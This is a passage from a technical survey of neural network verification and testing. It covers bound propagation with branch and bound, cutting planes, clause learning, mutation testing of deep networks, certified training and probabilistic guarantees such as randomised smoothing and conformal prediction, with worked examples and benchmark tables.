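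y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂), for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0

Wherever the conditions hold, the subtracted terms are zero or positive, so the right side never exceeds y. The verifier can then minimize the right side over all allowed inputs without enforcing the conditions. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the terms on the right cancel, giving a lower bound of 0 on y, which proves the property.

Gradient steps improve the multipliers, as they do the slopes, and any nonnegative values give a valid limit. If a case's conditions contradict each other, no input belongs to it. Raising the multipliers then raises the lower limit indefinitely, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete. They also proved that, for fixed l and u, β-CROWN's best limit equals that of the linear program with the same splits.

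### Cutting planes

These verifiers still failed on some properties that a general mixed-integer solver settled fairly quickly, sometimes without splitting. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the difference to cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra linear inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate.

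Two cuts are enough for the example. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1, the output a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) can never exceed 1 + x₂. By the same reasoning, a₂ can never exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these gives

y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2

This is the exact maximum, and it required no splits. The triangles could not give it because they treat each neuron separately, whereas each cut involves both neurons through x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2.

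GCP-CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, extends bound propagation to accept any such inequality, involving neurons in any layers and the on/off switches of the mixed-integer encoding. Each cut gets its own multiplier, as a split does in β-CROWN. To find good cuts, the method runs a commercial mixed-integer solver on the CPU with the solver's own splitting turned off. Meanwhile, the GPU runs branch and bound and adds new cuts as they arrive, so it never waits for the solver. Every cut is valid for the original problem, so it is also valid for every case split off from it.

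### Four years of speed-ups

Many researchers used the same benchmark, called oval20, which makes it possible to follow the progress. It consists of three classifiers of small colour photographs, named Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 properties each. Each property says that no change of up to a given size turns one image's class into one particular wrong class. These are the average times per property, with the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit:

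| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | Cases per property, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, linear programs | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) | 1,021 |
| α-CROWN | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) | 119,523 |
| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) | 208,018 |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s (0%) | 3.0 s (0%) | 3.9 s (0%) | 2,581 |

β-CROWN was faster than BaBSR even though it examined about 200 times as many cases, because it processed each case much more quickly. The splitting rule also helped, as β-CROWN took 226 seconds on Base with BaBSR's rule instead of 118. GCP-CROWN then reduced the number of cases by a factor of about 80. The table counts each unsolved property as only one hour, so it probably understates the improvement over the oldest verifier. But many of the older figures come from the verifiers' own papers, and the hardware was not the same throughout.

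On oval21, a harder benchmark, an attack (a search for counterexamples) had failed to refute 27 properties. GCP-CROWN proved 23 of them, while the best tools in the 2021 verification competition had proved 11. The mixed-integer solver alone, given tight bounds l and u from α-CROWN, proved 15. Zhang and colleagues developed GCP-CROWN for ReLU networks and noted that extending it to other activation functions could be difficult.

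The tool α,β-CROWN combines all of these methods and is still being actively developed. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers have since added a step that removes the parts of a case already proved safe. In proofs about controller stability, this step cut the total running time by more than half.

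### Remembering why a case failed

Branch and bound treats its cases as unrelated, so it may derive the same fact in many parts of the search. Suppose a verifier proves that no counterexample can have neurons 3 and 8 both on. Applying this fact everywhere would save time, and SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, have reused facts in this way since the 1990s. They would store this one as the clause "3 is off or 8 is off". In any later case where neuron 3 is on, the clause implies that neuron 8 is off, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

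*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduces a verifier called NeuralSAT. It gives each neuron a true-or-false variable that records whether the neuron is on, then alternates between logical and numerical reasoning. The logical part chooses a neuron's state and derives what follows from the stored clauses. The numerical part uses linear programs and α-CROWN-style bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is possible, NeuralSAT identifies the earlier choices responsible, stores a clause that forbids that combination, and jumps directly back to the relevant choice.

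The numerical part can also determine whether a neuron is on or off. In a two-neuron example from Duong and colleagues, no counterexample is possible with the second neuron off, so NeuralSAT records that it must be on. With that condition added, the first neuron's input is at least 0.5, so the first neuron must be on too. NeuralSAT therefore never needs to split on the first neuron, and one more check completes the proof.

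A poor early choice of neurons can still leave the search stuck. NeuralSAT therefore restarts after a set number of cases (300, for example) or a set time, using a different order of splits but keeping the learned clauses. Ordinary branch and bound would gain little from restarting, because it has no clauses to carry over. On one difficult benchmark, learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved by 53%. Across the competition benchmarks that Duong and colleagues tried, the prototype came second to α,β-CROWN.

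Reluplex and Planet already analysed conflicts to find combinations of splits that could not work, as Bunel and colleagues had noted. Duong and colleagues argue that both tools lost most of the benefit because they handled the splits inside the linear solver, where the clause learning could not access them.

### What a verifier gives up by stopping early

A verifier that computes bounds and never splits into cases is fast and sound, but incomplete. When its bounds are too wide, it can only return "unknown", and more time does not help. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, never splits, to measure how many problems can be solved without it. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and then stops.

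How much splitting into cases helps depends heavily on the network. Wang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3, CROWN-style bounds alone certified 1% of the images, taking 0.1 seconds per image. Adding β-CROWN's splits raised this to 70.5%, but took 21 seconds per image. The true figure could not exceed 76.5%, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack found counterexamples for them. For a larger classifier of colour photographs, bounds alone certified 24.1%, and splitting raised this to 24.8%, the maximum possible for that network.

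A verifier can also use the time to compute a tighter relaxation. Semidefinite programs, which add constraints on products of neuron values, can give tighter limits than linear relaxation. On the same digit classifier, a verifier that used them certified 43.4% of the images and took more than 20 hours per image. Branch and bound certified a larger share within seconds. If it runs out of time, the worst limit among its remaining cases is still a valid limit for the whole problem.

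## Mutation testing carried over to neural networks, 2018 to 2021

A verifier can only check a property that someone has written down. Nobody has written down properties for most networks, so developers judge them by their accuracy on a test set. Developers can use mutation testing to evaluate the test set.

The simplest approach would be to run an ordinary mutation tool on the code that trains the network. Jahangirova and Tonella (*An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, 2019) tried this on five training programs, each 52 to 176 lines long. Of the 389 mutants, 176 crashed. The researchers excluded another 68, mostly because they never trained or saved a network, or because they misreported its accuracy. The largest available test set killed only 50 of the remaining 145, and 19 of those 50 had lost a layer or scaled their data differently. Training code contains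 little to mutate, since it mostly lists the layers, sets a few numbers and calls a library. The network's behaviour depends far more on the training data and the weights, so researchers designed mutation operators for those too.

### Faults in the data, the code and the weights

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, proposed 16 operators. Eight work at the source level, changing the training data or the training code, and every mutant they produce needs its own training run. The other eight work at the model level, changing a copy of the trained network, which takes no training at all. Later papers call the results pre-training and post-training mutants. ("Pre-training" here means only that the fault is in place before training starts.)

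| What changes | Operators in DeepMutation |
|---|---|
| Training data | Duplicate some examples; give some the wrong label; delete some; change their order; add noise to some |
| Training code | Remove a layer; add a layer; remove a layer's activation functions |
| Trained weights | Add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to some weights |
| Trained neurons | Shuffle a neuron's incoming weights; block its output; invert its sign before the activation function; swap two neurons in a layer |
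| Trained layers | Deactivate a layer; add or duplicate a layer; remove a layer's activation functions |

The small network b − max(0, b − a), which computes the minimum of a and b, illustrates some of the model-level operators. Blocking its only neuron leaves the output b. The test a = 1, b = 2 kills this mutant, because the output is 2 instead of 1, but the test a = 2, b = 1 does not. Inverting the neuron gives b − max(0, a − b), which is wrong whenever a and b differ. Shuffling the neuron's two incoming weights produces the same mutant. If noise raises the weight on b inside the neuron from 1 to 1.03, the output for a = 1, b = 2 becomes 0.94. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much error the tester tolerates.

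Shen, Wan and Chen published a similar tool, MuNN, in July 2018. Its five operators alter a trained network by changing weights, changing biases, deleting input neurons, deleting hidden neurons or replacing activation functions. According to Jahangirova and Tonella, the evaluation used two classifiers of handwritten digits, deleted between 1 and 20 neurons at a time, and ran each mutant ten times because the operators choose their targets at random. MuNN reported how much accuracy each mutant lost, but it had no mutation score and no rule for how large a loss counted as a kill.

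In 2019, DeepMutation++ kept DeepMutation's eight model-level operators and added nine for recurrent networks, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from step to step. The new operators alter the weights, the memory, or the gates that control what stays in memory.

Some of these operators are still in use. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) uses weight noise, weight shuffling, neuron blocking and neuron inversion. It leaves out layer removal because earlier studies suggested that the resulting mutants are too easy to kill.

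### A score that counts classes

Mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original, so Ma and colleagues removed the inputs that the original network got wrong. They also discarded any mutant that misclassified more than 20% of the remaining inputs, since a badly broken network is little help in judging the quality of the tests.

The ordinary mutation score was not much use for networks. With thousands of test images, at least one will nearly always change class, so almost any test set would kill almost every mutant. Ma and colleagues therefore counted classes. A test set T kills class c of a mutant m if it contains an input that the original correctly assigns to c and the mutant does not. The score is

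mutation score = Σₘ |KilledClasses(T, m)| / (|M| · |C|)

where M is the set of mutants, C is the set of classes, and the sum runs over all the mutants. Suppose there are three classes and two mutants, and the test set kills two classes of the first mutant and one class of the second. The score is then (2 + 1)/(2 · 3) = 0.5.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the score reflects test quality on two digit classifiers and one classifier of small colour photographs. They compared samples of equal size, one drawn evenly from all ten classes and the other drawn mostly from a single class. The even sample always had the higher score. This is a weak check, because a score that counts classes is almost certain to be higher for a sample that covers them all. The mutants' average error rate, which doesn't count classes, was also higher on the even sample, though sometimes by a small margin.

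Ma and colleagues also computed the score separately for each class. For one digit classifier, images of 3s scored 6.25% out of a possible 10%, the lowest of any digit, which suggests that the test set needs more varied 3s. They presented their operators only as a way to measure test data, not as imitations of human mistakes.

### Why one training run is not enough

In DeepMutation, a class is killed if the mutant misclassifies even one input from that class that the original model classified correctly. But because training is partly random, two runs of the same code can also differ in this way without a planted fault.

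Ma and colleagues knew of this problem and fixed the random seeds so that each training run was exactly repeatable. This does not fully solve the problem, because changing even a few labels changes the course of training, and the resulting network may differ from the original in the same ways as one trained with a new seed.

Post-training mutation avoids retraining, but its operators involve chance. *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two mutants made by applying DeepMutation++'s neuron inversion to the same digit classifier differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points. When the operator was applied once to each of two separately trained copies, the difference was 63 points.

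Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a statistical definition of killing. The tester trains the original n times and the mutant n times, measures the accuracy of every network, and compares the two groups. The test set kills the mutant if two conditions hold:

- p < 0.05, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect.
- d ≥ 0.2, where d is Cohen's effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

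The second condition matters because, with enough training runs, even a negligible difference becomes statistically significant.

Suppose five trainings of the original network give accuracies of 0.91, 0.92, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and five trainings of a mutant give 0.89, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.90. The averages are 0.912 and 0.896, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.010. Therefore

d = (0.912 − 0.896)/0.010 = 1.6

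and a standard t-test gives p ≈ 0.035. Both conditions hold, so the test set kills the mutant. A tester who had trained each network only once might have concluded otherwise. Of the 25 ways to pair one original with one mutant, four show no difference in accuracy and one shows the mutant ahead.

However, if the true effect were exactly this size, comparing five training runs against five others would miss it about 40% of the time. Jahangirova and Tonella used 20 or 25 runs per mutant and also checked the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

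### What the statistical definition changed

They then reassessed 20 operators from DeepMutation and MuNN on four image classifiers and a network that steers a simulated car. This took 23,760 mutants, 16,300 of which needed training. For 17 of the operators, they found settings that produced mutants that the tests could kill, but that not every test set would kill. The other three, which shuffle the training data, duplicate part of it or change biases, never produced a killable mutant. The result for shuffling is unsurprising, because other researchers had already proposed, as a property for testing learning software, that the order of the training data should make no difference.

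Most operators that alter the training data had no detectable effect until they changed at least 25% of it, but DeepMutation's experiments had changed 1%. Many of its data mutants were probably indistinguishable from a retrained copy of the original network, and the classes counted as "killed" may have reflected only the randomness of training.

A fixed threshold, such as a one-point drop in accuracy, is an alternative to a statistical test. Jahangirova and Tonella found that fixed thresholds missed some mutants and gave inconsistent results on others. On one digit classifier, they deleted a growing share of the training images of zeros. The statistical test detected the damage once 75% were gone. A one-point threshold detected it only at 99%, and then in only 21 of 25 runs. A ten-point threshold failed even with every zero deleted, presumably because zeros make up slightly less than a tenth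 of the images. On a classifier of colour photographs, the one-point threshold counted some mutants with 5% or 10% wrong labels as killed in some runs but not others, though the statistical test found no effect until 25% of the labels were wrong.

For the steering network, they counted a mutant as killed if its steering angle was off by more than a threshold on at least one image. Every mutant met this condition in every run. The statistical definition works for both classifiers and networks that output numbers, whereas DeepMutation's score works only for classifiers.

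Jahangirova and Tonella also compared easy and hard test sets of equal size. The hard ones contained images that the original network misclassified or classified with low confidence. On all four classifiers, the hard set's mutation score was 5 to 37 percentage points higher. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, was never higher for the hard set. These results support using the mutation score to compare test sets, at least for image classifiers of this size.

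### DeepCrime: operators from real mistakes

Unlike the operators described so far, those in *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) come from records of developers' actual mistakes. The paper draws on three earlier studies of real faults, based on Stack Overflow questions, GitHub reports and code changes, and interviews. Two of the researchers reviewed the material and removed faults that crash the program, because a mutant that crashes doesn't help evaluate the test set. The team defined 35 operators and implemented 24.

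Five of the 24 operators alter the training data by changing labels, deleting examples, adding noise, making rare classes rarer, or copying examples of one class and labelling them as another. The rest mostly reproduce poor choices in the training code, such as a learning rate so small that each adjustment of the weights is tiny, too few passes through the data, or the wrong loss function (the measure of error that training minimises). Ten of the 11 operators left out would change the network's layers, for example by adding or removing one. A change to one layer often requires changes to others, so the mutant may crash.

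*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) traces the 24 operators to 793 real faults. It also notes that DeepCrime works only with Keras, a neural network library, and plants one fault at a time, while a real program may contain several.

DeepCrime uses the statistical definition of killing with a stricter effect-size threshold, d ≥ 0.5, and trains the original and each mutant 20 times by default. The mutant in the worked example, with d = 1.6, also meets this threshold.

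Its mutation score deals with two difficulties at once. Many operators have a setting, such as the percentage of examples to delete, and some settings are too weak for any test set to detect. DeepCrime uses the training data as a reference, because a network should be most sensitive to the examples it learned from. If K(test) is the set of settings at which the test set kills the mutant, and K(train) is the same for the training set, then

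mutation score = |K(test) ∩ K(train)| / |K(train)|

Suppose the training set kills every mutant with more than 5% of the examples deleted, while the test set kills them only when at least 25% are deleted. Deletion can go up to 99%, so the operator's score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5) = 0.79. The overall score is the average across operators.

### Searching for mutants that are hard to kill

Deleting 99% of the training data produces a mutant that almost any test set can kill, and deleting 1% probably produces one that none can. The informative mutants lie just above the weakest killable setting. DeepCrime finds this point by binary search:

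1. Try the most extreme setting. If the mutant survives, give up on the operator.
2. Try the middle of the range.
3. If the mutant dies, continue in the lower half. If it survives, continue in the upper half.
4. Stop when the remaining range is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points.

If the weakest killable deletion were 30%, the search would try 99%, 49.5%, 24.75%, 37.1%, 30.9% and 27.8%, and then stop. These six settings would require 120 trainings of the mutant. Binary search works only if a stronger setting always does more damage. For choices from a list, such as the loss function, DeepCrime tries every option.

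To check that a killable mutant is not trivial, Humbatova and colleagues estimated a killing probability for each input x:

p(x) = (number of original–mutant pairs in which the original is right about x and the mutant wrong)/n

They called a mutant trivial if these probabilities averaged at least 90% over the training set. The experiments covered a digit classifier, a speaker recogniser, a film recommender, a steering network for a simulated car, and a network that estimates where an eye is looking. Across 670 settings and 13,400 trainings, only 13 mutants were trivial, and 12 of those had a changed loss function. Two operators never produced a killable mutant. One removes the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, and the other changes the dropout rate, the share of neurons that training switches off at random.

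Redundant mutants, which inflate the score in ordinary mutation testing, appeared here too. About half of the killable mutants of the digit classifier and the speaker recogniser were redundant, as were 37 of the 40 for the steering network. The steering network's high count was almost entirely due to one mutant, with 18.75% of the labels in one group changed, which was so hard to kill that the inputs likely to kill it also killed nearly all the others.

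### DeepCrime against DeepMutation++

A useful mutation score should fall when the tests get worse. Humbatova and colleagues made a weak version of each test set. For the classifiers, they kept only the inputs on which the network was completely confident, which left 4,813 of the 10,000 digit images. They defined sensitivity as the relative drop in the score:

sensitivity = (strong score − weak score)/strong score

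| Network | DeepMutation++: weak, strong | Sensitivity | DeepCrime: weak, strong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.05, 0.06 | 14% | 0.12, 1.00 | 88% |
| Speakers | 0.06, 0.08 | 27% | 0.47, 0.85 | 45% |
| Steering | 0.19, 0.20 | 3% | 0.00, 0.77 | 100% |
| Eye gaze | 0.28, 0.33 | 17% | 0.62, 0.93 | 33% |

DeepCrime was more sensitive than DeepMutation++ on all four networks. Humbatova and colleagues suggest this is because its operators come from real faults and the faults are present while the network learns. But some of the gap may come from differences in scoring. DeepMutation++'s score was the average share of mutants that each input kills, whereas DeepCrime's score depends on whether a whole test set passes a statistical threshold. The researchers also left out DeepCrime operators whose results were too noisy to judge, including eight on the digit classifier.

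### Other uses for mutants

When a mutant of an ordinary program survives, the programmer can tell from the altered line what to test next, but can't tell from a neural network's changed activation function which image is missing from the test set. *DeepMetis* (2021) presents a tool that automatically searches for new inputs that kill surviving mutants. The enlarged test sets detected 63% more mutants on average. They could also kill mutants that had not been used in the search, so the new inputs were not merely fitted to particular faults.

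Mutants can also help testers choose which inputs to label, which matters when people must label them by hand. PRIMA, a 2021 method, prioritises inputs whose predicted class changes under many small mutations of the network or the input. The network is more likely to misclassify these inputs, so labelling them first exposes errors sooner.

Mutation testing can also help detect adversarial inputs while a network is in use. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) found that mutants of a network change the classification of adversarial examples more often than that of normal inputs. The detector runs each incoming input through several mutants, counts the changes, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the rate is suspiciously high. This doesn't require knowing the input's correct class or which attack produced it.

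Mutants can also help developers locate a fault in a network that performs badly. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduces deepmufl, which mutates parts of the faulty network and ranks them by how the test results change. If altering one part makes failing tests pass, for example, the fault is probably in that part. On a benchmark of 109 bugs, deepmufl found almost twice as many as the other tools, including 21 that none of them detected, but it was slower. Using only a selection of the mutants halved its running time and lost 7.55% of the bugs it had found.

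## Training networks to be provable, and guarantees with a probability attached, 2018 to 2026

Verifiers became far faster between 2017 and 2022, but most trained networks remained too hard to verify, including some that resist attacks well. Networks are usually made resistant by adversarial training, in which an attack searches at each step for a small change to an image that raises the network's error, and the network then trains on the changed image. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used this method to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 88.23% of the test images correctly, and 73.26% stayed correct under a strong suite of attacks with ε = 2/255, which lets every colour value change by up to two brightness levels. Yet a verifier given up to ten minutes per image could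 certify only 1.2% of the 500 images tested.

The attacks cannot show whether the images in between are robust, because a failed attack does not rule out a successful one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that the network still classified correctly after ten attacks of 200 steps each. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a 2.

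Some researchers responded by training networks to be easier to verify. Others settled for guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

### Training on the worst case

Gowal and colleagues trained networks using interval bounds, which take the least computation. For each training image, they compute an interval for every class's score over all images within ε of it. They then assume that the correct class gets the lowest score in its interval and every other class gets the highest. If the correct class still scores highest, this proves that the network classifies all these images correctly.

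The loss, which training minimises, combines the error on the ordinary scores z with the error on the worst-case scores ẑ:

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here y is the correct class and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The error ℓ is the cross-entropy, log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It is small when z_y is much larger than every other zᵢ.

Suppose the scores are 3, 0 and 1.5, the first class is correct, and the intervals are 2 to 4, −1 to 1 and 0 to 3. The worst-case scores are then 2, 1 and 3, so the third class might score highest. The ordinary error is 0.24, the worst-case error is 1.41, and with κ = ½ the loss is 0.82. Most of the loss comes from the overlap between the intervals, so training mainly separates them.

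Training is unstable if the worst-case error has its full weight from the start. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and gradually lower κ to ½ while raising ε to its target. They often set the target above the ε used in testing, because the resulting networks generalised better.

Interval bounds are usually far too wide to prove anything about a deep network, but training on them favours weights that make them tighter. For the earlier example max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), intervals gave a maximum of 4 instead of 2. The network max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) also has a maximum of 2, and intervals find it exactly because the two neurons share no inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of the test images, and a mixed-integer solver raised this only to 32.04%. The best earlier result was 21.78%.

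Training with intervals was also fast. One pass through the training data for a small digit classifier took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier provable method based on linear relaxation. This speed let Gowal and colleagues train a network on downscaled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They certified 6.13% of the images at ε = 1/255, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was 16%, compared with 51% after ordinary training.

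### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Networks trained with linear relaxations have consistently done worse than networks trained with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds, which should make the worst case used in training more accurate. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research.

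One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and hard to minimise. For example, if a neuron's input lies between −1 and 0.99, CROWN's rule for choosing slopes gives a lower bounding line with slope 0, and the output's lower limit is 0. If the upper end rises to 1.01, the slope switches to 1 and the lower limit drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump, which misleads gradient-based training. With interval bounds, the lower limit stays at 0 in both cases.

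The other explanation is that interval bounds, though loose on most networks, are nearly exact on networks trained with them, and that training with other relaxations does not have this effect.

### Combining attacks with bounds

Interval training overestimates the worst-case loss, which pushes the network towards functions that are easy to bound but fit the data poorly. Adversarial training underestimates it, because the attack may miss the worst input. Since 2023, the most successful methods have used estimates between these two.

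SABR first runs an attack, then computes intervals over a small box around the input the attack found. The box has half-width λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and lies entirely inside the original region. With ε = 8/255 and λ = ¼, for example, the intervals cover changes of only 2/255 around that input, so they widen much less as they pass through the layers.

MTL-IBP simply mixes the two losses:

L = α · L_interval + (1 − α) · L_attack

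Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and setting α = 1 gives interval training. Neither SABR's loss nor this mixture is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The final proof is still valid, because a sound verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network learns to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it learns to give the teacher's class probabilities even on attacked images. Both methods still use interval bounds to keep the new network provable. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the interval loss from 0.05 towards 0.0005, ordinary accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

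### The price in accuracy

Melis and colleagues collected most of the results below, and the 2026 competition networks come from Ladner and colleagues. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet contains larger photographs in 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67, about 0 | 73.55, about 0 | 46.78, about 0 |
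| Intervals, better tuned | 67.49, 55.99 | 48.51, 35.28 | 26.77, 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86, 63.61 | 52.71, 35.34 | 30.58, 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82, 64.41 | 54.28, 35.41 | 35.97, 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55, 64.60 | 55.13, 35.52 | 43.78, 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21, 65.08 | 53.69, 35.84 | 40.06, 28.19 |
| 2026 competition networks | 83.54, 66.04 | 57.19, 35.49 | 41.21, 27.81 |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72, 56.94 | 54.84, 40.39 | 25.69, 18.18 |

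The zeros are estimates based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified in 1,000 seconds each. At ε = 2/255, the competition network's standard accuracy is about five points lower than with adversarial training. At 8/255 it is 16 points lower, the network misclassifies 43% of unaltered photographs, and nearly two thirds of the test set still lacks a proof.

Since 2018, certified accuracy has risen from 50% to 66% at 2/255, but the best ReLU result at 8/255 has risen only from 32.04% to 35.84%. Better tuning of the original interval method accounts for most of the gain at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reached a similar conclusion by tuning four methods equally thoroughly and comparing all their best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, the older methods were still among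 the best when standard accuracy mattered more. At the smaller ε values, SABR did best on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy.

The published figures are probably also too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, every method did worse on the test set.

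A larger network doesn't reliably improve certified accuracy. A wider version of the competition network at 2/255 had higher standard accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%), though the verifier ran out of time on another 14%.

SortNet avoids much of the difficulty because its design guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to any input value. If the top class leads by more than 2ε, no allowed change can overturn it, so a proof takes one subtraction. SortNet has the best certified accuracy at 8/255 by a clear margin, but it is well behind on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

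### Randomised smoothing

Certified training has worked mainly on small images. For full-size photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved a method that treats the network as a black box, so its size and internal structure don't matter. The method turns the network f into a new, smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, it adds random noise to many copies, runs f on each, and takes the most common answer:

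g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

This means that every colour value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose f assigns class A to the noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is above ½. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then assigns class A to every image closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. If no other class has a probability above q = 0.05, the more general formula (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)) gives 0.73.

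The proof considers the worst f that is consistent with p. When an attacker shifts x by a distance d, the noisy copies shift by the same distance. The worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and for this f the probability of class A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50% at worst, where the majority may change. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

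R measures Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes), so it cannot be compared with the ε used so far. A distance of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. A distance of 0.64, spread equally over all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet photograph, allows each value to change by less than half a level.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates a lower limit from random copies. If all of 1,000 copies receive class A, p is at least 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies receive class A, R rises to 1.91.

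With 99.9% confidence, no change to x of Euclidean length below R alters the answer of g. The uncertainty comes only from the noise drawn during certification, and the guarantee covers every change within R, including those chosen by an attacker. It does not cover f, which may still fail on a tiny change to x, or establish that class A is correct. In use, the system must also estimate g from a limited number of noisy copies, so each prediction has a separate, small chance of differing from g.

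Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy fell to 12% and standard accuracy to 44%, because the best results at larger radii required more noise, which hides image content. At the time, no other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods leave the network unchanged and weaken the property from "every input" to "nearly every input". The verifier NNV uses a conformal method for large networks. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present it as a complement to sound analysis for problems where an exact guarantee is infeasible. The newer tool n2v also includes a conformal method.

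*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a basic version while developing methods for networks that label every pixel of an image. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the input set and draw two independent groups of inputs from it.
2. Run the network on the first group and use the outputs to fix a centre and a typical spread for each output value.
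3. Run it on the second group, the calibration set, and score each result by its largest deviation from the centre, measured in spreads.
4. Sort the scores and choose one near the top. The box of all outputs with at most that score is the estimated reachable set.

*PCA-DDReach* (2025) summarises the principle as taking one of the sorted samples as the desired quantile. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list. If the 990th of 999 calibration scores is chosen, the box contains the new output with probability at least 990/1000, or 99%. If the whole box lies within the acceptable outputs, the property holds with at least that probability.

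This 99% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set gives a worse box. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) therefore states both the share of violations allowed and the confidence that the true share is no higher. If the box uses the largest of m scores, the chance that more than a share v of inputs falls outside it is at most (1 − v)ᵐ. For v = 1% and m = 1,000, that is about 0.00004. The method scales well because this formula doesn't depend on the number of weights.

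The guarantee assumes that calibration inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs encountered in use. A box calibrated on uniform pixel noise therefore covers only that kind of noise, not fog, a dirty lens or an attacker. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses robust conformal inference to allow for some difference between the two distributions, but engineers still have to judge how large a difference to allow for.

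### Whether a probability is good enough

Probabilistic guarantees are easiest to justify when no other guarantee is available. On a very large network, a sound verifier usually runs out of time or returns "unknown", whereas sampling gives a definite but weaker answer. Engineers also already accept small failure probabilities for hardware.

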